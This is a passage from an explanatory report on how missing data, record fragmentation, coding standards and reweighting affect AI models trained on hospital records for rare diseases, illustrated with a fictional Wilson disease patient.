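These signals stop working when doctors start ordering tests for different reasons. Suppose 1,000 young adults with a tremor include ten with Wilson disease. Neurologists order a ceruloplasmin test for 80 of them, including eight of the ten with the disease. A model can learn that a patient who gets the test has a 10% risk and one who doesn't has a 0.2% risk. If the hospital then starts testing every young adult with a tremor, the average risk among tested patients falls to 1%, but a model that relies on the order alone still predicts 10% for all of them.

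Small administrative changes can have the same effect. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who write nothing when a routine check finds no problem. If managers then require them to tick a box for every check, a blank no longer means what it did in the training data.

A model can also change the behaviour it learned from. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* discusses models that use the absence of a cholesterol test as a predictor. If doctors fill in a score chart by hand, they can see that a missing test affects the score, and may start ordering the test more often. They are less likely to do so if the record system calculates the score in the background.

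*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers can't generally remove the effect of doctors' decisions and keep only the biology using routine records alone. If doctors order a test partly because they suspect what it will show, developers can't tell from the records what the untested patients' results would have been.

Comparing hospitals doesn't solve the problem. In a worked example by Shahin and colleagues, patients whom a model can't distinguish have outcomes that differ by 9.6 percentage points between hospitals, even though the disease works identically at both. Agreement between hospitals wouldn't prove that the biology is the same either. Tests that staff perform on every patient are more useful because doctors don't choose who gets them, but other conditions must still hold, such as every hospital using the same test method.

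### Filtering and filling the gaps

The simplest way to handle incomplete records is to train only on patients whose records seem complete. Kar and colleagues suggest this for researchers who can't link their data to other sources. But it can exclude healthy people, because someone who sees a doctor once a year may have a complete record that looks almost empty.

Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, tried every combination of 16 filters meant to select patients with complete data. Most filters selected older people and more women, and they could remove many people whose data were complete. Filters also select sicker patients, because they have more data. In Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), *Hidden in plain sight*, patients with severe, life-threatening illness had about five times as many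 days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

Lee and colleagues trained a model to recognise well-covered patients from the network's records alone. It missed 60% of the well-covered Hispanic patients and 35% of the white ones. After an adjustment for fairness, it missed 46% of the Hispanic patients and 50% of the white ones, so the gap narrowed partly because the model got worse at recognising well-covered white patients.

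Hospitals can fill some gaps from their own notes. Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* that, for 675 of 1,260 lung cancer patients at an Atlanta cancer centre, the registry entry on whether the cancer had spread was missing or unknown. A language model that read these patients' notes agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time on a small sample. But a model can't recover what happened at another hospital unless someone mentioned it in the notes.

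### Linking one patient's records

Linking records means finding the entries in different databases that belong to the same person. Health information exchanges do this during treatment, so a doctor who sees Dana for the first time can request documents from her other providers. But those documents may not reach the research warehouse, so a corpus built from it may still lack them.

Linking a patient's records is easiest where everyone has a single identifier. In Taiwan, a third party matched hospital records to insurance claims using national identity numbers. Kar and colleagues used the insurance policy number, date of birth and gender, and matched 98.7% of patients. Without a shared number, researchers have to rely on details such as names and addresses. Strict matching rules leave some patients' records split as if they belonged to two people, while loose rules can merge two people's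 records, so that one patient appears to have the other's hepatitis.

Such links are still uncommon in the United States. Lee and colleagues blame privacy rules, data governance and technical difficulty. Kar and colleagues add that many data use agreements forbid linking.

Claims also have limited value for a language model. They can show that another hospital treated Dana for liver failure, which lets a developer change her label from 0 to 1, but they don't include that hospital's notes. They also leave out care that the insurer didn't pay for.

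### Epic Cosmos

Cosmos is a shared database for health systems that use record software from the American company Epic. It combines each patient's records from different health systems into one history. By August 2025 it held de-identified records on more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, most of them American. Only health systems that contribute data can use it.

In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Comet on 115 billion events from 118 million of these patients. Comet predicts the next coded event in a patient's history. To estimate a patient's risk, the researchers have Comet generate many possible futures. If 9 of 60 simulated futures include liver failure, the estimated risk is 15%.

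Comet generally matched or beat models trained for a single task across 78 tasks. For predicting readmission within 30 days, its largest version had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best single-task model. Results improved steadily with scale. The researchers found that the best way to use more computing power was to increase the model's size and its training data by about the same factor, roughly 3.3-fold each for ten times the computing power.

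Comet also avoids the problem of different units. The researchers divided the results for each combination of test and unit into ten groups of equal size and gave the model only the group. Dana's ceruloplasmin would probably fall in the lowest tenth whether the laboratory reported 8 mg/dL or 0.08 g/L. But an extreme result looks the same as a slightly low one if both are in the same tenth.

Cosmos reduces fragmentation but doesn't end it, because patients also get care from providers outside the network. Waxler and colleagues excluded people who lacked two in-person visits within two years, which removed many patients with poor coverage but also some healthy ones. They tested Comet on a random 10% of the remaining patients. As in the example of the two groups, an event treated outside Cosmos would be missing from both the training and the test data. The researchers did not report results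 for particular groups of patients.

Informative missingness also makes results harder to interpret. For most of the 18 diseases in one experiment, the largest Comet model flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before their diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues caution that the model may have been responding to tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected the disease.

Comet has other gaps that matter for rare diseases. Its training data covers only adults, although a later model, *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), also covers children. Comet uses no clinical notes and only the 1,000 most common numeric laboratory tests, which may not include ceruloplasmin.

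### Federated training

Many hospitals can't send their records to a shared database, including the German hospitals whose notes are closed to outsiders. Federated training lets them build a model together while each keeps its own records. The standard method is federated averaging, which Google researchers introduced in 2016:

1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a short time.
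3. Each hospital sends the updated parameters back to the server, but not the records.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends out the result for another round.

If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* training examples and its updated parameters are *w*ₖ, the new model is

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

Suppose Northside has 3,000 notes and Southside has 1,000. If training moves one parameter to 0.60 at Northside and 0.20 at Southside, the new value, weighted by number of notes, is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50. Sharing parameters is safer than sharing notes, but attackers can sometimes recover details of the training data from the updates.

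Averaging does not make the hospitals' formats match. A very simple model might have one parameter, the ceruloplasmin level below which it flags possible Wilson disease. Northside reports in mg/dL, so training there produces a cut-off of 20. Southside reports in g/L, so training there produces 0.20. The weighted average is 15.05. At Northside, the shared model now misses patients with levels between about 15 and 20. At Southside, it flags everyone, since even a healthy result is about 0.30. Further rounds don't help, because training at each hospital moves the cut-off towards that hospital's units and the server averages the two again. A larger model could learn both cut-offs if the records always included the unit. Otherwise, someone has to convert the data at each hospital before training starts.

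Federated averaging doesn't combine a patient's records from different hospitals either. Suppose everyone in group B from the earlier example is a patient at the same two hospitals, and each hospital treats 100 of the group's 200 heart attacks.

| What the hospitals do | Patients in the data | Heart attacks in the data | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train separately | 1,000 each | 100 each | 10% |
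| Train by federated averaging | 1,000 each | 100 each | 10% |
| Pool records without matching patients | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Match patients, then pool records | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Pooling the records without matching patients counts every patient twice, so the rate stays at 10%. Federated averaging doesn't correct the rate either, because it combines two models that each learned the same wrong one. Only matching each patient's records gives the correct rate of 20%.

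## What do data standards repair, and what do they leave?

Matching Dana Marsh's records would bring her history together, but Northside would still write "WD" and Southside "hepatolenticular degeneration", and their copper results would still be in different units. Hospitals and researchers adopt data standards to remove such differences. Terminologies assign codes to medical concepts, exchange formats let one record system send data to another, and common data models arrange records from many hospitals in the same way for analysis. A hospital can do one of these jobs well and the others badly.

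A sentence by Dana's neurologist can be followed through all three:

> Likely Wilson disease: KF rings in both eyes, ceruloplasmin 8 mg/dL, no jaundice, blamed tremor on coffee for 8 months.

### Naming each fact

No single terminology suits the whole sentence. ICD has a code for the disease, used mainly for statistics and billing. SNOMED CT, a much larger terminology for clinical use, covers diseases, findings and procedures. LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) has terms for laboratory tests. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) has terms for findings such as the rings and the tremor. Orphanet gives every rare disease an ORPHAcode, which for Wilson disease is 905.

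If both hospitals attach the same code, a program no longer has to work out that "WD" and "hepatolenticular degeneration" are one disease. Units are harder because a LOINC code specifies the substance, the sample and the kind of quantity, but not the exact unit. Northside's 8 mg/dL and Southside's 0.08 g/L are both a mass per volume, so they share a code, and a model that gets only the code and the number will treat Southside's result as 100 times lower. Urinary copper has the opposite problem. Northside reports it in micrograms and Southside in micromoles, which are different kinds of quantity in LOINC, so one test gets two codes.

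### Sending and arranging the record

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), an exchange standard from the organisation HL7, divides a record into small units with fixed fields, such as one unit for each condition or observation. openEHR uses a detailed template, called an archetype, for each kind of clinical entry.

The most widely used common data model for analysis is the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) model. It has separate tables for data such as conditions, measurements and drugs, and engineers translate each local code into one of its standard concepts. The National COVID Cohort Collaborative, a large American research project, is built on OMOP, according to *Breaking Digital Health Barriers Through a Large Language Model–Based Tool*. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is much simpler. It turns a record into a list of events, each with a patient number,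 a time, a code and sometimes a value, which is close to the format models train on.

| Part of the sentence | FHIR | OMOP | MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson disease | Condition with a code | Row in the condition table | Event with a code |
| "Likely" | Status "provisional" | Status field, if someone fills it in | No standard field |
| Rings in both eyes | Finding with a body site | Row for the rings; "both eyes" may need another | Event; "both eyes" only if the code includes it |
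| 8 mg/dL | Value and unit | Value and unit | Value; the unit needs an extra field or a place in the code |
| No jaundice | Finding marked absent | Separate row, if an engineer creates one | Event, if the code includes the "no" |
| Tremor for 8 months | Date of onset | Start date | Event, dated to the onset or to the visit |
| Blamed it on coffee | Free text | Stored note | Text, if the engineer keeps it |

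The table shows what each format can hold, but real records usually contain less. Terminologies probably have no code for blaming a tremor on coffee, so the reason for Dana's delay would be missing from training data made up only of coded events.

In *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for converting 198 openEHR archetypes into OMOP tables to measure how well one format fits into the other. OMOP had no standard concept for 8.59% of the main identifiers, so those entries got the code 0, meaning unknown. Of the individual items in the archetypes, 87.2% had no place in the main row and needed extra rows linked to it. An item in an extra row is kept, but a researcher who extracts only the condition table will miss it. The 87.2% figure also doesn't separate these items from any that OMOP can't represent at all.

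Merging distinct values also lost information. The heart failure scale in openEHR divides class III into IIIa and IIIb, but the terminology available in OMOP had no codes for these subclasses, so both became class III. Some OMOP columns received two kinds of data, such as the time of an event and the time of the session in which staff recorded it. A model that learns from the order of events could then learn the wrong order.

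MEDS avoids some of this because it doesn't require a standard concept. *EHR2Trace* (2026), which describes converting 846 million events from three datasets, notes that MEDS keeps the hospital's own code for any event that still lacks a standard one. The rare event stays in the data, but another hospital's model won't recognise its code.

### Codes for rare diseases

*The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of the 6,527 rare diseases in Orphanet's July 2025 release had an exact equivalent in other terminologies.

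| Terminology | Rare diseases with an exact match |
|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 415 (6.4%) |
| ICD-11, statistical codes | 958 (14.7%) |
| ICD-11, Foundation | 3,013 (46.2%) |
| SNOMED CT | 6,191 (94.8%) |

ICD-10 has a code for 97.4% of the diseases, but the code is usually broader than the disease. *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification of Diseases* matched 5,664 ORPHAcodes to 1,700 codes in Spain's edition of ICD-10, an average of 3.3 diseases per code. The study had a separate category for codes shared by 50 or more diseases. If 50 equally common diseases share a code, a model that always predicts the right code still has only a 1 in 50 chance of identifying the disease from the code alone.

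The loss of precision is as large for the rare diseases that hospitals and registries encounter in practice. *ORPHAcodes use for the coding of rare diseases* examined 2,576 ORPHAcodes in use in the Czech Republic, Malta, Romania, Spain and the Italian region of Veneto, and 83.4% were more precise than the matching ICD-10 code. In *Measuring the impact of rare diseases in Tasmania, Australia*, only 4% of patients in a validation group had any of 1,028 listed rare-disease codes in their hospital data. The researchers then built a list of 1,940 codes, but broader lists also include more patients with common diseases.

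ICD-11 could fix much of this if hospitals store its Foundation identifiers. The Foundation layer gives every disease a permanent identifier, while the statistical list has codes only for some. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the number of rare diseases in ICD-11 at about 5,500 and recommends recording the Foundation identifier. A hospital that stores only the statistical code will continue to record many rare diseases under shared codes.

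Estimates of ICD-11's coverage of rare diseases differ. Orphanet's figure is 46.2%, but this is a minimum because Orphanet had not finished its ICD-11 mapping. *Let's not Miss the Opportunity to Improve Rare Disease Reporting* (Zvolský, Daňková and colleagues, 2024) seems to show far better coverage, finding that only 376 items linked to ORPHAcodes lacked a unique representation in ICD-11. The two teams may also have applied different tests of a match.

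SNOMED CT has improved its coverage of rare diseases the most. *Rare diseases in ICD11*, a 2015 article, reported that SNOMED CT covered 32% of Orphanet's list in 2013. It now covers 94.8%, but this helps a corpus only if clinicians enter SNOMED codes and engineers keep them. Many hospitals still export the ICD codes they use for billing.

ORPHAcodes are also useful for building a corpus because Orphanet never reuses a code for a different disease, and usually names a replacement when it retires one. Orphanet also has a code for patients who remain undiagnosed after full investigation, who make up as many as half of all patients with rare diseases by one estimate that Lucano and colleagues cite. This code lets a developer tell an unsolved case from a patient who has no rare disease, whereas a missing diagnosis code could mean either.

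### Wrong links and vague parents

A wrong link between two terminologies can do more damage than a missing one. Maturity-onset diabetes of the young (MODY) is a rare inherited form of diabetes. *Impact of single and combined rare diseases on adult inpatient outcomes* reports that Orphanet's data files linked it to E11.9, the ICD-10 code for ordinary type 2 diabetes without complications. The researchers noticed the error because E11.9 was the most frequent of the supposed rare-disease codes among the study's inpatients. A developer who trusted the link would have labelled many people with type 2 diabetes as MODY patients, and a model trained on those labels would have learned that MODY is common and looks just like type 2 diabetes.

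Converting between editions of ICD causes less visible losses. Jeanselme and colleagues had to convert Columbia's older ICD-9 codes to ICD-10. When a code had several possible equivalents, they chose the most frequent. When the hospital's data didn't contain the resulting code, they used its broader parent. They dropped codes that the official conversion table didn't list. These defaults are reasonable, but the first favours common diseases and the other two tend to remove rare ones.

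Stricter rules need far more labour. For *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), Wu, Wang and Rus converted MIMIC diagnoses to ICD-11 and let software accept only one-to-one matches. Those matches covered about 10% of the diagnoses, and medically trained annotators worked through the rest. The researchers also removed entries that named only a symptom, so a patient coded only with "tremor" would have dropped out of the dataset.

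Some local codes have no counterpart abroad. *Kineret*, an account of Israeli hospitals moving to OMOP, reports that OMOP's vocabularies don't include a national extension of ICD-9, that individual hospitals had made further changes, and that descriptions were in Hebrew. An automated method handled about 85% of the terms, and experts mapped the other 15% by hand. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* uses custom identifiers for terms that OMOP lacked. These identifiers keep the information, but another site can use it only by adopting the same identifiers.

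Even perfect mapping doesn't remove the effects of billing practices. Under the official American coding guidelines, if a diagnosis is still "likely" at the end of a hospital stay, the coder treats it as established. After an outpatient visit, the coder must code the symptom instead. Dana's sentence would therefore be coded as Wilson disease if she had been on a ward and as tremor if she had been in a clinic. Both codes would be correct and would map cleanly to OMOP, but they would give a model different records of the same patient.

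### A format for single cases

Rare disease researchers have their own standard for describing a patient, the phenopacket. It is a structured file on one person that usually records findings as HPO terms and may also include test results, genetic data, treatments and the diagnosis. The format became an international standard, ISO 4454, in 2022.

The phenopacket format keeps details that most hospital codes lose. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* gives the example of a child with severe daily infantile spasms that began in the first year of life and stopped at the age of four. The child's phenopacket also records that doctors looked for delayed development and did not find it. Dana's phenopacket could list the tremor with its onset, the rings and the low ceruloplasmin, and mark jaundice as excluded, but it would again leave out the coffee.

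Most existing phenopackets come from published case reports, which curators convert by hand. *A corpus of GA4GH Phenopackets* describes a version of the open collection Phenopacket Store with 4,916 cases of 277 diseases. The collection had grown to 6,668 cases of 475 diseases in the version used for *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*. The Glasgow study took only the findings from a later release, although the format can also record onset and severity.

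The phenotype retriever in that study can compare a patient with a disease only if curators have described both in the same vocabulary. Hospitals would need to record findings in that vocabulary to benefit, but most use shorthand such as "+KF rings".

### Can language models do the mapping?

A language model could read "+KF rings" and supply the code, but asking for the code directly works badly because models invent codes or pick the wrong one. In *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for the LOINC codes of common laboratory tests, and it was right for 26% of the Chinese test names and 21% of the English ones. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, discarded every SNOMED code that a language model proposed and looked up the names instead.

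Better systems first search the terminology for likely candidates and then have the language model choose among them. Wu and colleagues built one for LOINC that coded 81% to 90% of names correctly, depending on the model, when choosing from 1,487 common codes. When it had to choose from all 104,054 LOINC codes, the best model's accuracy fell from 90% to 41% in Chinese and 39% in English. The study also kept only frequently used tests, so it may have excluded one as unusual as ceruloplasmin.

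The right mapping is uncertain. Two trained graduate students independently mapped the tests and agreed on only 63.4% of them. They disagreed mostly about the sample, such as serum or plasma, and a senior doctor made the final choice. Human coders of medical records also make mistakes, with reported error rates as high as 20%, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*.

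*OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system on 13,390 phrases using HPO, the vocabulary that matters most for rare diseases. The system chose the right term for 86.75% of them, compared with 81.68% for the best earlier method. The choice of language model made little difference, far less than the wording of the phrase. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 87.7% and two DeepSeek models slightly less.

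| Words shared by the phrase and the HPO term | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 99.9% |
| Many | 84.1% |
| Few | 74.6% |
| None | 58.1% |

The researchers measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the phrase and the term together. Southside's "Brown ring at edge of both corneas" shares only "ring" with "Kayser–Fleischer ring", so the overlap is one word out of nine, or 0.11. Phrases of four or more words were also difficult, at 73.2%. The software therefore has the most difficulty when a clinician describes a sign without knowing its name, as might happen early in a rare disease.

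In some errors, the language model chose a broader parent term instead of the exact one. It first matched a phrase about persistently elevated homocysteine to "abnormal circulating homocysteine concentration", which could mean too much or too little homocysteine. A final step that compares neighbouring terms corrected this error, but it added only 0.1 points across all the phrases. The study also started from phrases that someone had already picked out of the text. If software found 90% of the relevant phrases in a note and mapped 87% of those correctly, it would capture about 78% of the findings.

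A tool for mapping diagnoses and surgical procedures to SNOMED CT did better in a test on terms from nine South Korean university hospitals. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right concept was among the tool's first five suggestions for 89.7% to 98.7% of diagnoses and 82.6% to 99.2% of surgical procedures, depending on the hospital network. A person still has to choose from the five. Part of the tool's success came from reusing mappings that partner hospitals had already confirmed. The researchers also expanded abbreviations by hand, because "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. Several of them work for Kakao Healthcare, which developed the tool.

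Models are less accurate at dating events than at identifying them. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model filled in registry forms from patients' records and matched the human consensus exactly on 87% of 4,214 answers. Two human abstractors had agreed on about 98% of questions before settling their differences. The model averaged 96.1% on whether a patient had received a drug or experienced a certain event, but 62.0% on when events happened. An event with the right code but the wrong date would put a patient's history in the wrong order.

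### Do shared codes help a model move?

Researchers have tested whether models trained on coded records work at other hospitals that use the same data model. Models that read notes face the differences in wording described earlier. In an early test in 2024, Guo and colleagues at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children used a model that a Stanford team had pretrained on records from 2.57 million patients. The model performed about as well in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV as conventional models trained on all the local examples, even though only its final prediction step was trained on local data. After further pretraining on local records, it needed fewer than 1% of those examples to match the conventional models.

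Later tests without local pretraining went less well. Jeanselme and colleagues applied another Stanford model, Mamba, to Columbia's records, which were also in OMOP format before conversion to MEDS. They ranked eight methods on 14 tasks by how well each separated patients who had an outcome from those who didn't. With plenty of data for the final step, the Stanford model had an average rank of 7.64, the worst of the eight, while the same kind of model pretrained at Columbia averaged 3.79. The imported model did not recognise some of Columbia's codes. The researchers couldn't test a second Stanford model because they had too little information about the laboratory units in its training data.

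*Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* reports that a model pretrained on data from a Toronto hospital had no token for 69.8% of the events in MIMIC, even though both datasets used OMOP concepts in MEDS format. A common data model standardizes how hospitals name events, but two hospitals can still record different events, and here one treats children and the other treats adults. Many tokens also combined a test with a range of results, so a familiar test with an unfamiliar kind of result counted as unknown.

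Even so, the Toronto model's average AUROC on 13 tasks was 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model pretrained on MIMIC. The gap was small even though the Toronto model ignored most of the record, probably because the tasks involved outcomes such as death, a long stay or an abnormal blood test, which routine measurements predict well. An average like this barely reflects performance on rare diseases. If the code for Wilson disease were among the missing tokens, the model would ignore it and the score would hardly change.

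These studies show that shared codes aren't enough for a model to transfer without losing performance. None of them trained the same model with and without standardised data, so they don't show how much the codes contribute. Differences between the patients also account for some of the loss.

### Names instead of codes

If a model can recognise "hepatolenticular degeneration" as Wilson disease, hospitals may not need to agree on codes at all. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *PORTER*. A conventional model learns a separate token for each code, so it cannot represent a code that was missing from its training data. PORTER instead uses a language model to turn each event's written description into a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so PORTER can still use a description that was not in its training data.

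The researchers pretrained PORTER on records from the Toronto hospital with OMOP's names for events, and it matched a conventional model on 74 tasks there. They then tested it on the same patients with the hospital's own names in place of OMOP's, so that only the names changed. PORTER kept 97.1% of the average AUROC of a model trained on the hospital's names. That percentage slightly overstates how well PORTER did, because guessing already scores 0.5. If the model trained on the hospital's names scored 0.85, PORTER would score about 0.825, which is 93% of that model's improvement over guessing.

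On MIMIC, PORTER did better than the conventional model on 31 of 36 tasks. The conventional model dropped 69% of the events because it had no tokens for them. This test isolates the effect of the changed names less well than the first, because the patients and the kind of care also changed.

PORTER also addresses the problem of units. When the record includes the laboratory's normal range, the model gets the result's position in that range, where 0 is the lower limit and 1 the upper. If Northside's range for ceruloplasmin is 20 to 40 mg/dL, Dana's 8 becomes (8 − 20)/(40 − 20) = −0.6. At Southside, with a range of 0.20 to 0.40 g/L, her 0.08 also becomes −0.6. If the range is missing, PORTER uses the logarithm of the raw number, log(1 + *v*)/7, so the same result becomes 0.31 at Northside and 0.01 at Southside.

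These results are weaker evidence against standardising than they seem, because none of the records were raw. The researchers had mapped MIMIC to OMOP before the test, and the Toronto hospital's own names came from a warehouse that its staff had cleaned and validated. PORTER relies on descriptions that make sense by themselves, as "Measurement: ceruloplasmin" does. A local label such as "CERU-2 (old)" might not be clear enough, and "WD" could mean Wilson disease or well developed.

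A more radical option is to write out the patient's whole history as text and give it to a language model. When Guo and colleagues compared PORTER with one such method, PORTER scored higher on 69 of 74 tasks and used far less computing power. A stronger language model might close that gap, but the best current evidence favours a middle course, in which hospitals keep clear descriptions, units and normal ranges and rely less on everyone choosing the same code.

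### What the law requires

American law regulates medical record software more than what doctors record in it. The United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) lists the data that certified software must be able to exchange, including diagnoses, laboratory results and clinical notes. A federal rule published in January 2024 made version 3 of the list the minimum from 1 January 2026. The software must have a place for Dana's ceruloplasmin result, but the rule doesn't require a doctor to order the test or code the rings in her eyes.

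The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which began operating in December 2023, connects health information networks across the country. Joining is voluntary. It helps doctors get a patient's records from elsewhere, but research wasn't among its original purposes, so it doesn't give developers a linked corpus.

The European Union has gone further on research. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force on 26 March 2025 and takes effect in stages:

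| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's main technical rules |
| March 2029 | Exchange of patient summaries and electronic prescriptions; research access to most kinds of health data |
| March 2031 | Exchange of medical images, laboratory results and discharge reports; research access to remaining kinds, such as genetic data |

From 2029, researchers and companies can apply to a public body for access to health records, including to train AI systems. They will have to work in a secure computing environment, and patients can opt out. Outsiders could then get access to some of the German hospital notes that Hahn found closed to them, because access will no longer depend on each patient's explicit consent. The exchange rules will not apply to Dana's ceruloplasmin result and discharge letter until 2031.

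Rare-disease codes have weaker legal backing. Lucano and colleagues report that European guidelines recommend ORPHAcodes in patient summaries, and HL7 has registered an official identifier for the terminology, so FHIR messages can carry the codes. In May 2025, the World Health Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging countries to consider adopting ICD-11 and, where appropriate, a system such as ORPHAcodes.

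## Can reweighting or synthetic notes make up for missing cases?

Data standards can keep a corpus from losing its existing Wilson disease cases, but they can't add new ones. Developers who can't get more real cases can give the existing ones more weight, use data from similar diseases, or have a language model write synthetic notes.

### Counting a rare case more than once

Suppose a corpus has one note on each of 1,000 young adults with a tremor, ten of whom have Wilson disease. Oversampling means showing the model those ten notes more often than the rest. Loss weighting has the same effect on average, but instead of copying notes it multiplies each note's loss by a weight. If note *i* has loss ℓᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, training minimises

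L = Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose the average loss is 6.0 on the ten Wilson notes and 2.0 on the other 990. With equal weights, L is 2.04, and halving the loss on the Wilson notes lowers L by only 0.03. If each Wilson note has a weight of 99, the ten notes together count as much as the other 990. L is then 4.0, and the same improvement lowers it by 1.5.

Giving a note extra weight adds no new variation. If half of all Wilson patients had slurred speech, about five of ten different patients would have it, but all ten copies of Dana Marsh's note would mention it. The copies would also all mention coffee, and a model could learn that coffee is a sign of the disease.

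Weighting also distorts the base rate. In the example, Wilson disease accounts for 1% of the notes but 50% of the weight, so a model would learn to give young adults with a tremor a 50% chance of having it, on average. Developers can correct this afterwards by dividing the model's odds by 99. A 90% chance of Wilson disease, or odds of 9 to 1, would become odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%. This is easy for a classifier that outputs a probability. If a language model writes its diagnosis as free text, developers would first have to make it score each candidate disease.

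A milder weighting distorts the base rate less. Goncalves, Liu and Ray (2026), in *EHRAdapt*, used one to train classifiers for infectious diseases. They divided by each class's "effective number" of examples instead of its actual number, *n*:

effective number = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), with β = 0.999

The effective number of examples in a class levels off at 1,000, so adding examples to a common class hardly changes its weight. One training set had 80 patients with hepatitis A and 3,582 controls, which gives effective numbers of about 77 and 972. Each hepatitis A patient therefore counted about 13 times as much as a control. Weighting by the actual numbers would have made it 45 times as much.

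### Borrowing from related conditions

A rare disease may resemble a more common one. For example, doctors use liver tests to monitor both Wilson disease and hereditary haemochromatosis, a much more common disease in which iron builds up in the liver and other organs. A model that treats the two as related can apply some of what it learns about haemochromatosis to Wilson disease.

EHRAdapt does this for coded records. Like PORTER, it starts from the numbers, *z*, that a language model produces from each event's written description. It then adapts them to the patients' records:

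*e* = *Pz* + *r*

Here *e* is the event's final list of numbers, *P* is a conversion that all events share, and *r* is a correction specific to one event. When training adjusts *P* to fit thousands of haemochromatosis records, the numbers for Wilson disease also change, because the two diseases have similar *z*.

Goncalves and colleagues trained EHRAdapt on the records of about 4 million Kaiser Permanente patients in Northern California. The median type of event appeared about 20 times and the most common 87.6 million times. The researchers attached EHRAdapt to each of three unchanged general language models and measured how well it predicted a patient's next event. To check whether the event descriptions mattered, they shuffled them among events of the same kind, such as diagnoses. Average loss rose by only 0.04, but loss in the two rarest of ten frequency groups rose by 2.4 and 3.6. The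 average barely reflected these larger increases because the most frequent group made up 98.6% of the test events.

They then tested whether the model could identify infections from the previous two months of a patient's record. The rare infections formed six groups of 218 to 348 patients each, including malaria, typhoid and hepatitis A. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model finds most true cases with few false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.015 on the rare groups.

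| Method | Seven commoner infections | Six rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| EHRAdapt | 0.405–0.421 | 0.233–0.247 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) on event counts | 0.373 | 0.190 |
| Average of the description numbers | 0.356 | 0.162 |
| Same language models, reading the record as text | 0.290–0.303 | 0.113–0.126 |
| Same models, further trained on the records as text | 0.230–0.285 | 0.088–0.117 |

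Removing the descriptions lowered EHRAdapt's score by 3.6 to 5.1 points out of 100 on the rare groups and by 1.3 to 2.5 on the more common infections, so borrowing helped most where data were scarce. But EHRAdapt still scored far lower on the rare groups, and a disease with 250 patients is not rare by the standards of most genetic disorders. Half of the test examples were controls, whereas almost nobody in an ordinary clinic has one of these infections, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem there. All the patients also came from one health system.

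An earlier model, RAREMed, used a different method to extract more information from the same records. Zhao, Wu and colleagues built it to recommend medication for patients in MIMIC (*Leave No Patient Behind*, 2024). Before being trained to recommend drugs, it was trained on two tasks that needed no extra labels. One was to predict whether a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures belonged to the same patient, and the other was to reconstruct a patient's codes from the model's numerical summary of them. Both tasks teach a model which codes occur together.

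The researchers divided patients into five equal groups by how common their rarest diagnosis code was. They scored each recommendation by dividing the number of drugs on both the model's list and the doctor's by the number on either list. On MIMIC-IV, the practice tasks raised the score from 0.441 to 0.452 for the group with the rarest codes and from 0.472 to 0.477 for the group with the most common, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a fifth. Overall, RAREMed scored 0.463, compared with 0.458 for the best earlier method.

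RAREMed also beat a version that oversampled patients with rare codes, both in overall performance and in consistency across the five groups. But that version was trained without the practice tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether oversampling helped or hurt. "Rare" is also used loosely here, because the rarest group contains a fifth of all patients by design. Many of them probably had an ordinary illness with an uncommon code.

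### Rewriting real notes

A language model can turn Dana's "+KF rings, cerulo low" into "Examination showed Kayser–Fleischer rings, and the ceruloplasmin level was low." Having both versions in the corpus should help a model that would otherwise depend on one doctor's phrasing, but they still describe only one patient.

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to rewrite 4.6 million MIMIC notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words. They then trained and tested classifiers on the rewritten notes and compared them with classifiers trained and tested on the originals. Both sets of classifiers performed about equally well at predicting deaths, readmissions and payment groups. Classifiers using notes rewritten whole scored 4% to 10% lower at assigning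 ICD codes, which depends on small details, but rewriting in chunks closed much of that gap.

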